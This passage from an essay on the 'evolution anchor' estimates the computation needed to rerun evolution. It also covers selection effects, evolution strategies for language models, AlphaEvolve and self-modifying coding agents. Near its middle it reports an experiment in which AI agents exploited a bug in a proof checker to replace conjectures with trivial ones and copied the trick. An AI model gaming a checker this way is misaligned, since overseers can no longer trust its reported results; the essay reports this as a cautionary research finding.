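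Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, calculate that running a computer powerful enough for Minecraft (about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOPS) for a billion years would take 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Running the hardware for one global simulation of the atmosphere for as long would take 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Both figures are negligible beside 10⁴¹ FLOP, but they are also too low, because a computer that can run Minecraft for one player couldn't simulate an environment for 10²¹ worms.

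Using as much computation for the world as for all the brains in it would only double Cotra's total. Spread over the Earth's surface, that 10²⁵ FLOPS would give every square of ten metres by ten metres the power of about four Minecraft computers. That might be enough for animals the size of a dog, but each worm's share would be only 10,000 FLOPS to simulate the soil, the smells in it and the neighbouring worms. If every worm needed its own Minecraft computer, the total would rise to 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. The size of this correction therefore depends on whether the smallest creatures need rich surroundings, which nobody knows.

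Jennifer Lin, who also reviewed Cotra's report, adds that a rerun needs simulated bodies, with senses and limbs, to connect the brains to the world. Lin thinks simulating the world could take a significant fraction of the total computation but gives no number. Even if it took 90%, the total would only be ten times higher than without it, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. Lin's other worry is harder to quantify. Evolution searched among brains whose wiring loops back on itself and changes during life, and Lin doubts that anyone can even specify the full range of designs it tried.

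The largest estimate comes from a blogger called Meandering Moose, who argues in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* that the calculation shouldn't single out brains, because natural selection acts on whole animals. The blogger proposes simulating every atom at one FLOP per second. With 10²⁸ atoms in a person, 10¹⁰ people, a factor of a million for everything else and 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁶⁰ FLOP. (The post gives 10⁷⁰, which Ahuja and Schmidt attribute to a typing error.) One FLOP per second for each atom is almost certainly too little, because atoms affect each other.

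Meandering Moose is right that selection acts on whole animals, but a programmer who wants to evolve a mind doesn't have to simulate their atoms, or organs such as the kidneys. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the environment most like nature is the best one for evolving intelligence. They expect more from an artificial world that rewards abstract reasoning, and they think a good test could score a brain with far fewer operations than simulating its whole life would take.

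### Counting energy instead of neurons

Ege Erdil asks how much computation the Earth could have done with the energy it had, which avoids the question of what to simulate. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Erdil starts with the 4 × 10²⁴ joules that the planet receives from the Sun each year. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, called the Landauer limit, is about 3 × 10⁻²³ joules at 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of outer space. Dividing the yearly energy by this limit gives about 10⁴⁷ erasures a year.

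Erdil then reduces this figure for four reasons. Each FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, which lowers the figure by two or three orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Real physical systems fall short of the limit by another four or five orders. Evolution used only a small part of the sunlight, which removes two or three more, and the Earth is about a hundred times warmer than 3 kelvin, which removes another two. That leaves roughly 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. The total would be 10⁴³ if every reduction were at the top of its range, and 10⁴⁶ if every one were at the bottom.

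Ahuja and Schmidt prefer to convert energy into FLOP at the rate that a human brain or body achieves, which gives upper bounds of 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. These are lower than Cotra's figure, and they depend heavily on how much energy reached nervous systems. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOPS on about 20 watts, a billion years of sunlight at the same efficiency would allow 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP. To get 6 × 10⁴⁰, only about one joule of sunlight in three million can have powered nervous systems. That fraction isn't absurd, since plants capture little of the sunlight, animals eat only some of the plants, and most of an animal's energy goes to the rest of its body. But relying on it makes the result an estimate rather than a firm upper bound. The result also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment, because simulating a natural process such as rain can take more energy than the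 process itself.

| Estimate | What it counts | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt | Energy, used as efficiently as a human body or brain | 2 × 10⁴⁰ to 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Cotra | Nervous systems of worm-like ancestors | 10⁴¹ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, corrected | All neurons, from least to most detail | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |
| Erdil | Energy, starting from the physical limit | 10⁴⁵ |
| Meandering Moose | Atoms of living things and their surroundings | 10⁶⁰ |

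### What an engineer could save

All these figures are for natural evolution, which was not aimed at producing intelligence. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so selection often works against it. Where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. Much of evolution also consists of parasites and immune systems adapting to each other, and the same lethal mutations keep recurring. An engineer could select for intelligence alone, give the creatures gradually harder tests, and intervene when the population stopped improving.

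By the breeder's formula, steady selection for brain volume would have enlarged brains about a thousand times faster than evolution did, which suggests a saving of three orders of magnitude. Shulman and Bostrom don't offer an overall figure, writing that the savings could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude", for all anyone knows.

That range covers almost every possible answer. Taking 5 orders of magnitude off the corrected lower estimate leaves 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, which is still far out of reach. Taking off 25 leaves 3 × 10¹⁶, which a single modern AI chip could do in under a minute. Nobody has evolved a mind with so little computation, so if tricks that good exist, nobody has found them. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that savings could rescue the argument from evolutionary algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn reasoned instead that if evolution is such an inefficient search method, the computation it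 used is a poor guide to how much engineers will need, and cut the weight on Cotra's evolution anchor from 10% to 3%.

### Why every civilisation finds that intelligence evolved

Every estimate so far has assumed that simulating one Earth would be enough, but evolution may have needed extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, brains improve smoothly from the simplest nervous system to the human level, and most planets with life produce intelligence. In the other, good designs are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces intelligence.

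The inhabitants of that one lucky planet would have an unbroken line of ancestors, and so would the inhabitants of an ordinary planet in the easy case. Neither group could tell from this alone which case they were in. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves in worlds that produced observers.

Shulman contrasts intelligence with echolocation in bats. Suppose echolocation evolves either on 1% of planets like Earth or on all of them. People could have existed without bats, so finding bats on Earth multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis over the first by 100. Finding intelligence on Earth doesn't count as evidence in the same way, because people could not have existed without it.

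Philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, and Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main positions with a story about a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone in room 7 wonders how the coin landed.

Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers of their kind who actually exist. After heads, everyone is in one of the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1% are, so the person in room 7 should think heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, people should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so before looking at the room number, the person should think tails 100 times as likely. Seeing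 the number 7 then favours heads by the same factor, so the two outcomes end up equally likely.

Self-sampling alone doesn't show whether intelligence was easy or hard to evolve, because all evolved civilisations would find that it had evolved, however hard it was. People therefore have to look for other evidence. Self-indication overwhelmingly favours the easy case, which would produce 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with people like us as the hard case. Even if all the other evidence made the hard case a trillion trillion times as likely, someone who accepted self-indication should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve.

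If intelligence evolved very quickly everywhere, few observers would find themselves on a planet where it took 4.5 billion years, or in a galaxy with no sign of anyone else. Self-indication therefore still allows intelligence to be fairly rare, though nowhere near as rare as one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A bigger problem is that, under it, anyone who gives even a tiny initial probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must end up certain that it exists. I would be reluctant to base a forecast about computers on reasoning that leads to this conclusion.

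### What octopuses and crows add

Under self-sampling, the most useful evidence comes from abilities that evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses can remember, use tools and communicate by changing their appearance. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without having been taught, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

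Octopuses evolved tool use on a separate branch from ours, and humans could have existed without their doing so. If getting from a simple nervous system to tool use had required extraordinary luck, it would be very surprising for it to have happened twice. So that part of the path was probably not extremely hard.

The parts before and after it are less certain. The worm already had neurons, which Shulman and Bostrom describe as having evolved only once, and it might have had some obscure feature that made later brains easy to enlarge. Something similar happened with eyes, which evolved in many lineages but all rely on light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. We also know of no second example of human-level intelligence. That might mean the last step was hard, or that octopus brains are a dead end. But it might only mean that the first species to get there fills the niche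 and drives its rivals extinct.

The timing of evolution helps with the last step. The physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson studied what happens when success requires several "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Hanson compares them to locks that someone has to pick by trial and error within an hour. If five locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, most attempts fail. In the rare successes, the three hardest locks all take about the same time, because any attempt in which one of them takes long fails. Someone who sees only the successes can't tell a lock that would take ten hours on average from one that would take a million years.

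They can, however, learn something about how many hard locks there were. With more of them, successful people tend to finish closer to the deadline. If *n* hard steps have to happen in order, the chance of finishing within the first fraction *f* of the available time, given that one finishes at all, is

*f*ⁿ

Humans appeared roughly four-fifths of the way through the Earth's habitable period, which should last about another billion years. If evolving intelligence took seven hard steps, 0.8⁷ or 21% of the planets that produce intelligent life would have done so this early. With 20 steps, only about 1% would have. So there were probably not dozens of hard steps, but a few steps could each have been almost impossible.

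The model also implies that hard steps are usually hundreds of millions of years apart. One might have come just before humans, since completing it would have made them observers, but two within the six million years since the split from chimpanzees would be a remarkable coincidence. This is moderately good news for AI. Engineers already have computers, so they can skip any luck that went into the origin of life or of complex cells, though not so easily a hard step in the design of brains.

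Luck also affects how much computation a rerun would take. Erdil uses a model by Hanson in which a civilisation that expands through space arises on about one planet in 10²⁰. Simulating 10²⁰ planets would add 20 orders of magnitude to the computation, but Erdil estimates that the correction is at most about six, because one long run is much more likely to succeed than many short ones of the same total length. When success is very unlikely, the chance of completing *n* hard steps grows with the *n*th power of the time available. With six steps, making a run 2,000 times longer raises the chance by a factor of nearly 10²⁰. With three steps, the run would have to be about five million times longer. Adding six orders of magnitude to Cotra's estimate gives 10⁴⁷ FLOP. If everything that matters for general intelligence evolved in the last ten million years, Erdil thinks no correction is needed.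 Longer runs would not be a practical solution in the extreme case of one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, where even seven steps would require a run some 10¹⁴³ times longer.

### How the anchor compares with the AI of 2026

Actual AI systems now provide a check that was not available in 2012 or 2020. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes data on how the company's models had improved. Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That figure includes post-training, according to a forum discussion that began with backslashN's post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov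 warned that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, because the figure covers only "most" of the models.

Cotra's anchor of 10⁴¹ FLOP is enough for a million billion training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each. A model that used a hundred times as much computation as one of those runs would still be 13 orders of magnitude below the anchor. Training figures leave out experiments and abandoned versions, but a fair comparison should include them, since the anchor counts every animal that died without offspring. Including them could multiply the computation by a thousand and barely affect the conclusion.

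The evolution anchor now looks like a very poor forecast of how much computation AI would need. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the requirement every two or three years, but never to bring the evolution figure below 10³⁶ FLOP, which is 0.001% of its 2020 level. On that anchor alone, there was an even chance that someone could afford transformative AI by about 2090. It is debatable whether the AI of 2026 is transformative yet, but if it isn't, it is hard to see why getting there should take ten billion times more computation than models have used so far. They have used even less than the median for Cotra's smallest anchor, 10²⁷ FLOP, which is based on the computation that a human brain does over a lifetime.

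This failure is a bigger problem for people who used the evolution anchor to argue that human-level AI must be many decades away than it is for Cotra. She gave the anchor only 10% of the weight in her final forecast, which gave an even chance of transformative AI by about 2052. Yudkowsky had argued that biological anchors were useless because progress depends on new kinds of algorithm. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrated this argument with a Victorian scientist who tries to predict spaceships by extrapolating the size of ships until they are as big as the Moon. Carl Shulman replied that researchers usually find better algorithms soon after they get more computing power, so computing power could still be a good guide to progress.

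Anthropic's experience gives some support to both. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress for what the models can do with so little computation. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said computing power remains an important foundation for AI research, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). The experiments that lead to better algorithms also require computing power.

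As of 2026, nothing shows that 10⁴¹ FLOP would be too little, so the anchor has not been refuted as an upper bound. But it is 15 orders of magnitude above current practice, so it no longer rules out anything that people seriously expect. A rerun could also need well over 10⁴¹ FLOP if the simulated world had to be detailed, or if intelligence evolved on Earth only through unusual luck.

Claude took relatively little computation to build, but that doesn't reduce the amount needed to rerun evolution. Anthropic's developers started with text written by people, whose brains and cultures already existed, so they avoided repeating most of the work that the anchor is meant to measure. Their success supports the conclusion of the argument from problem difficulty, and no selection effect guaranteed that success, because people could have existed for a very long time without building AI. But it is much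 weaker evidence about whether intelligence was easy to evolve. A programmer who wants minds to arise among simulated creatures, with no human examples to learn from, still has to cut the required computation by many orders of magnitude.

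## Whether faster computers make evolution faster

Suppose someone could afford 10⁴¹ FLOP, or found a way to manage with far fewer. The run would still take time, and how long it took would depend on more than the total computation. A thousand computers can test a thousand animals of the same generation at once, but the next generation still has to wait for its parents. With enough computers to test a whole generation at the same time,

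elapsed time = number of generations × time to test one individual

The human line separated from the chimpanzee line roughly 6 million years ago, or about 300,000 generations of 20 years each. If a computer could simulate lives a million times faster than real time, each generation would take ten and a half minutes and the whole run would take 6 years.

A millionfold speed-up is conceivable, because a neuron needs about a thousandth of a second to fire, while a computer chip completes a step in less than a billionth. But simulating one moment of brain activity takes many steps, and extra computers help only with steps that can run in parallel. What an animal does at nine depends on what it learned at eight, so two computers can't simulate those years at the same time.

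Extra computers could instead simulate a larger population, which might reduce the number of generations needed. But the gains shrink as the population grows, as they did for the best idea in a group of people. The best of a million animals is on average only about twice as far above the mean as the best of 100, so even breeding from only the very best would about double the progress per generation while taking 10,000 times the computation. Rare useful mutations also turn up sooner in a large population, but enlarging the population is still an inefficient way to save time.

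### Amdahl's law and tests in the real world

Part of a test may have to happen outside the computer. Suppose each simulated creature spends 1% of its life, or 73 days out of 20 years, in a robot body in the real world. Those 73 days last 73 days however fast the computer is. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall gain in such cases:

overall speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

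Here *s* is the share of the original time that is not sped up, and *k* is how many times faster the rest becomes. With *s* = 0.01 and *k* = 1,000,000, the overall speed-up is just under 100, so the run takes about 60,000 years instead of 6. A computer a thousand times faster than real time would already give a speed-up of 91, and even an infinitely fast one could not exceed 100.

Brief human contributions also add up. If each generation has to wait ten minutes for one person to judge the results, the judgements alone would take about 5.7 years for someone working around the clock, or 25 years for someone working 2,000 hours a year.

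| What each generation involves | Time per generation | Time for 300,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| A 20-year life in real time | 20 years | 6 million years |
| The same life, simulated a million times faster | 10.5 minutes | 6 years |
| The fast simulation, then a ten-minute human judgement | 20.5 minutes | 11.7 years |
| The fast simulation, then one day of real-world testing | About a day | About 830 years |
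| A life with 1% in real time and the rest simulated | 73 days | 60,000 years |

Shulman and Bostrom considered using robots to avoid the computation needed for a realistic virtual world. They concluded that robots big enough to be visible to the naked eye, moving about in real time, might take millions of years to repeat important evolutionary developments. That would be no faster than nature, and somebody would also have to build robots that could survive and reproduce in the wild.

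Genewein and colleagues list "real time" among the fundamental limits that would apply even to a superintelligent AI. An experiment can run faster than reality only if a computer can simulate the system precisely enough. They give the weather, living organisms, economies and societies as examples of systems that may be too complex for this. To find out whether a new drug causes cancer after ten years, doctors have to follow patients for ten years. To find out how shopkeepers respond to a new tax, a government has to introduce it and wait. Bacteria can go through dozens of generations in a day, but they can't replace people in a study of taxes.

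A simulation can replace some of these tests, although someone has to check it against reality, which takes real time. A one-year check every 1,000 generations would add 300 years, while one every 100,000 generations would add only three. With the less frequent checks, though, the creatures would have 100,000 generations to adapt to any mistakes in the simulation, such as a wall they can walk through.

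### A score and a gradient

Gradient descent also works in steps that have to follow one another, but each step achieves far more. It uses a direction of change for every parameter, while evolutionary search has only a single score for each candidate. (A network's parameters are mainly its weights.)

In the earlier example with a single weight *w* and an error of (*w* − 3)², the slope at *w* = 0 was −6. Someone who can only measure the error could find that slope by testing *w* = −0.1 and *w* = 0.1. The error falls from 9.61 to 8.41, which is a drop of 1.2 over a distance of 0.2, or −6 per unit. At two tests per weight, a model with a billion weights would need two billion tests for a single step. Backpropagation, the usual method for computing gradients in a neural network, finds all billion slopes with roughly twice the computation of running the model once.

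Evolution strategies are a family of search methods from the 1960s that change all the parameters at once. The version that researchers now use on large models repeats three steps:

1. Make *N* copies of the model and add small random numbers to all the parameters of each copy.
2. Score every copy and work out how far it is above or below the average.
3. Change the original model by a weighted average of the random changes, moving towards those that scored well and away from those that scored badly.

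The bit-string program described earlier made the best copy the next parent. Here no copy survives, but all of them affect where the parent moves.

The trouble is that a random change to a billion parameters is almost entirely useless. Only one direction improves the score fastest, and there are nearly a billion directions at right angles to it. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculate how much of each step goes sideways in the simplest case, where the score changes steadily in one direction and measurements are exact:

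sideways movement ÷ useful movement = √((*d* − 1)/*N*)

Here *d* is the number of parameters. With 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, the model moves about 15,000 times as far sideways as in the useful direction. Making the two distances equal would take about 7 billion copies. A 2019 analysis by Vemula and colleagues found that the work required for this kind of search grows with the square of the number of parameters, so a model a thousand times larger would need a million times as much work.

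### Evolution strategies on large language models

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied evolution strategies to large language models, even though those calculations made the approach look hopeless. The method adjusted every parameter of models with up to 8 billion parameters. It used only 30 copies per step, where earlier work had used thousands for much smaller networks. The task was Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

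They compared the results with those of reinforcement learning, the usual method for such tasks, which uses gradients to make rewarded answers more likely.

| Model and number of parameters | Correct before training | Best result with reinforcement learning | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
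| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Evolution strategies beat reinforcement learning on all seven models that Qiu and colleagues tested, even though the researchers tuned reinforcement learning separately for each model and used the same settings for every evolutionary run. But Countdown is one narrow task, and it suits a method that needs only a score for the finished answer.

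Dailey and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, then found that some of the 30 copies did better than their parent early in training. Later, every copy did worse than the parent, yet the parent kept improving. This happened, for example, when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on small sudoku puzzles for 500 steps. Each copy attempted 800 puzzles at each step, so the run took 12 million attempts.

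Their explanation is that a large random change in any direction damages a model that is already fairly good. In a space with billions of dimensions, all the copies end up at nearly the same distance from the parent, so they suffer similar damage. The copies' scores differ according to whether they also moved slightly in the useful direction or slightly against it. Averaging cancels most of the sideways movement and keeps the useful part.

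The sizes of the steps show why this works. With the settings of the sudoku run, and again in the simplest case, the parent moves about half as far in the useful direction as a typical copy, but only about one eleventh as far sideways. Near the top of a smooth hill, the height lost grows with the square of the distance, so the parent loses only about 1/120 as much height from moving sideways as a typical copy does. The method is closer to a very rough estimate of the gradient than to survival of the fittest. When the researchers instead moved the parent a short way towards the single best copy, it improved more slowly.

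Even 30 copies may be more than some tasks need. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, improved several models at school mathematics and at sorting questions by type, using only two copies per step. They did this by leaving out the usual rescaling of scores. With two copies, rescaling turns any difference into +1 and −1, so a lucky guess on one question counts as much as a large improvement. A search can therefore fail because of how programmers handle the scores, even when the population is large enough.

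Other researchers have used very large populations. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, developed a method called EGGROLL that makes the random changes with less computation. A typical block of weights might be a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, or nearly 17 million numbers. EGGROLL generates two lists of 4,096 random numbers and multiplies them together to fill the grid, so each copy needs only 8,192 random numbers. For models with a billion parameters and large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster than ordinary evolution strategies. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that for a grid of this size the shortcut adds less than 0.1% to the random variation in each step. They also improved the method and applied it to models with up to 14 billion parameters.

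Such searches suit parallel computers very well. Each machine can test a different copy and send back only its score, because the other machines can recreate the random changes from a shared starting number. Gradient descent, by contrast, has to combine a number for every parameter across the machines. EGGROLL also needs less memory. In one comparison, it could process 1,024 answers at once on a single chip, compared with 64 for reinforcement learning. These savings shorten each generation, but the generations still have to run one after another.

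Almost all of this work starts with a model that gradient descent has already trained on human text. Countdown requires arithmetic that the model has seen many times, so the search mostly has to make existing abilities more reliable. Starting from random weights is harder. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model this way, using up to 1,048,576 copies per step. It needed 3.40 bits to encode each character of new text, compared with 3.58 for a different network that they trained by gradient descent. This is a success for evolution strategies, but good language models need less than one bit per character. Sarkar and colleagues also found that training from scratch required large populations, so using only 30 copies, or two, does not seem to work without an already trained model.

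The sideways movement may also do harm. A change that has no effect on sudoku might make a model worse at French, and a sudoku score would not show this. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Abdi and colleagues, which reports that evolution strategies cause "catastrophic forgetting" in language models, the loss of abilities they already had.

### When a language model proposes the changes

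Faster tests reduce one part of the elapsed-time formula. The other part is the number of generations, and the most promising way to reduce it is to stop making changes at random. Most random edits to a computer program break it, but a language model trained on a lot of code can propose edits that have a reasonable chance of working.

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) built at Google DeepMind, works in this way. A user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and a second program that scores any solution. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

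1. It picks a parent program from a database, along with some other earlier programs as inspiration.
2. It shows them to a language model with their scores and asks for an improvement.
3. It applies the suggested edits and runs the scoring program on the result.
4. It stores the new program and its score in the database, which keeps a variety of good solutions as well as the best one.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers using 48 multiplications, which also works for complex numbers. The school method uses 64, and a method Volker Strassen discovered in 1969 uses 49. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. One of these problems asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In ordinary space the answer is 12. In eleven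 dimensions the answer is unknown, but AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record.

AlphaEvolve also found practical improvements. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. Another change made an important calculation 23% faster and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so this was a small case of an AI system speeding up the training of its successors.

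Both evolution and the language model contributed to AlphaEvolve's results. Results were clearly worse when Novikov and colleagues gave the language model the same starting program every time, so that improvements could not build on each other. They were also worse when only a small language model proposed the edits. FunSearch, an earlier system with weaker models, needed millions of suggestions, while thousands are enough for AlphaEvolve.

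With so few candidates, AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing time to test each one, but the delay between generations then becomes a problem. The improved program for multiplying grids depended on 15 changes. If those changes had to follow one another and each took 100 hours to test on one machine, the run would last nine weeks. If 100 machines could share each test equally, the run would take 15 hours, with the same total amount of computing.

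Google now offers AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers, according to Google engineer Tamulevičius. Others have built open versions, including *CodeEvolve* (2025), which matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine test problems.

Related work applies the same idea to the AI agents themselves. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a hypothetical "Gödel machine", which would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible for real software, so the system in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) uses tests instead. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks some of them to modify their own code, and tests the results on programming problems. On SWE-bench, a collection of faults in real software, its score rose from 20% to 50%. The language model inside the agents stayed the same, as did the rules for picking agents,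 which the agents could not edit.

Newer systems relax some of these restrictions. In Hyperagents, a 2026 successor, the agents can also edit the procedure that produces the improvements, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which selects agents by how well their whole family of descendants does. This makes sense because a mediocre agent can have excellent descendants. But the score then depends partly on generations that don't exist yet, so a reliable judgement takes longer.

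These searches reach good results in few generations because their language models were trained on what people had already written. A programmer could use such a model to propose better brains for simulated creatures. The creatures might then evolve much faster, but they would no longer show what evolution can produce without human knowledge.

### Why a society is harder to score

All these systems depend on a score that a computer can calculate. Novikov and colleagues describe this as a key advantage of AlphaEvolve but also a limitation, because it rules out tasks that need manual experiments. Choosing the score can also take a long time. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding goals and scores that led it to valid solutions. Amdahl's law also applies to their time. If experts spend six months designing a score for a search that takes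 three days, finishing the search in a minute would shorten the project by less than 2%.

A strong search will also exploit any mistake in the score. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Many others copied the trick, although some objected and eventually organised a boycott. A measure of happiness would probably be easier to cheat than a proof checker.

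Mathematicians agree that 593 spheres are more than 592, but people often disagree about which of two societies is better. Suppose the average income in one simulated society is $50,000 and the poorest tenth live on $5,000, while in another the figures are $40,000 and $15,000. A search that scored average income would copy the first society, and one that scored the income of the poorest would copy the second. After a hundred generations, the two searches might have produced very different worlds. Adding health, freedom or military strength to the score would give people more to disagree about.

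Scoring each society would also require a long simulation, because the faults of a constitution may take 200 years to appear. At a thousand times real speed, one test takes 73 days, and 1,000 generations of societies take 200 years. At a million times real speed, the 1,000 generations take 73 days. Each society would need several runs, because wars and inventions depend partly on luck, but the runs could happen in parallel, so they would add more to the computation than to the elapsed time.

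Faster computers don't help if the simulated people behave wrongly. Google could test AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule on a simulator because it had detailed records of past jobs, and measurements after the rule went into use confirmed the results. But people, unlike jobs in a data centre, change their behaviour in response to a rule. When England taxed houses by the number of their windows, some owners bricked up their windows. Records of windows from before the tax would not have shown that they would do this. A simulation of a new institution has to get such reactions right, and the only sure check is to try the institution on real people in real time.

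A language model could grade the simulated societies instead. AlphaEvolve already has an option to use one for qualities that are hard to define, such as the simplicity of a program. A model could grade a description of a society in seconds, but the search would then find societies that the model rates highly from their descriptions. People who disagreed with its grades would have no more reason to accept the result than before.

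Some parts of social life have a score that is easy to measure and that most people accept. A city could use a search like AlphaEvolve's to set the timing of its traffic lights, with total waiting time as the score, and check the result in a week. This gets harder as the search is allowed to change more and as the effects of those changes take longer to appear.

Programmers could avoid choosing a score by letting simulated societies compete for land and food and keeping the ones that survive. Survival would then be the score, and a society can survive by conquering its neighbours.

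## Experiments that evolve agents in simulated worlds

Using survival as the measure of success is one of the oldest methods in artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in computer programs. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, short programs copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for memory and processor time. Soon there evolved parasitic programs that reproduced by running their neighbours' copying instructions. Avida, a later system, gives programs extra processor time for carrying out simple logical operations. Biologists have used such systems to test theories about, for instance, how animals came to learn by association.

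Neither system produced anything like an animal's mind. Many researchers in this field want open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new and more complex forms, as life on Earth has done. According to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025), they don't fully agree on how to define it, and some proposed measures make sense only in Avida. *JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) mentions a simulation called Geb that was reportedly the first to pass a statistical test of open-endedness, yet describes it as relatively simple. Since a system can pass such a test without evolving much, looking at what evolved in each world and where evolution stopped is more informative.

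### Cooperation games and larger brains

According to the social intelligence hypothesis, large brains evolved because dealing with other clever animals is hard. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, tested whether this could work in principle. They evolved small neural networks that played one of two games. In the first, the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players cooperates or defects, and a player's points depend on both choices:

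| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6 | 1 |
| Defect | 7 | 2 |

Defecting always earns one point more than cooperating, but two defectors get 2 points each, while two cooperators get 6 each. The other game, the snowdrift game, is like two drivers stuck behind the same snow. Each would prefer the other to dig, but digging alone is better than staying stuck.

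Each population had 50 networks, and every network played repeated rounds against all the others. Its chance of reproducing depended on its average points per round, minus a penalty for the size of its brain. Mutations could add or remove nodes, some of which did calculations while others stored a memory of earlier rounds. A network with none of these nodes could only always cooperate or always defect. The researchers ran ten populations per game for 50,000 generations each.

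Many networks evolved strategies like tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The table shows why memory can be worth having despite the penalty for a larger brain. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players average 6 points a round. A constant defector can exploit a tit-for-tat player only once, so the tit-for-tat player still averages 1.9, just below the 2 that defectors get against each other. Three tit-for-tat players in a population of 50 would therefore outscore the defectors, before subtracting the brain-size penalty.

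Selection for extra nodes was strongest while cooperation was rising from a low level. Once most networks cooperated, those that always cooperated could manage with fewer nodes, so they spread. Defectors then exploited them, cooperation fell, and the cycle could begin again. Some networks cooperated at first and defected later, which gave an advantage to opponents that could recognise this strategy.

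This is good evidence that social life can favor larger brains despite the burden of maintaining them. It is weaker evidence that social life was the main cause of larger brains in our ancestors, because McNally and colleagues did not compare their games with an equally hard problem that involved no other players. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations with larger brains cooperated somewhat less on average, and their level of cooperation varied more.

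The program let the brains grow to at most ten nodes of each kind, and their only decision was whether to cooperate. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, found that strategies for the same dilemma evolved towards a fixed point. Conditions such as the mutation rate and the amount of memory determined whether that point was cooperation or defection.

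### An arms race with boxes and ramps

In the best-known example of agents setting each other harder problems, two teams play hide-and-seek. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI describe the game in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). An autocurriculum is a series of lessons that arises from the agents' own competition. The agents improved through reinforcement learning rather than reproduction, so the two teams adapted to each other without natural selection.

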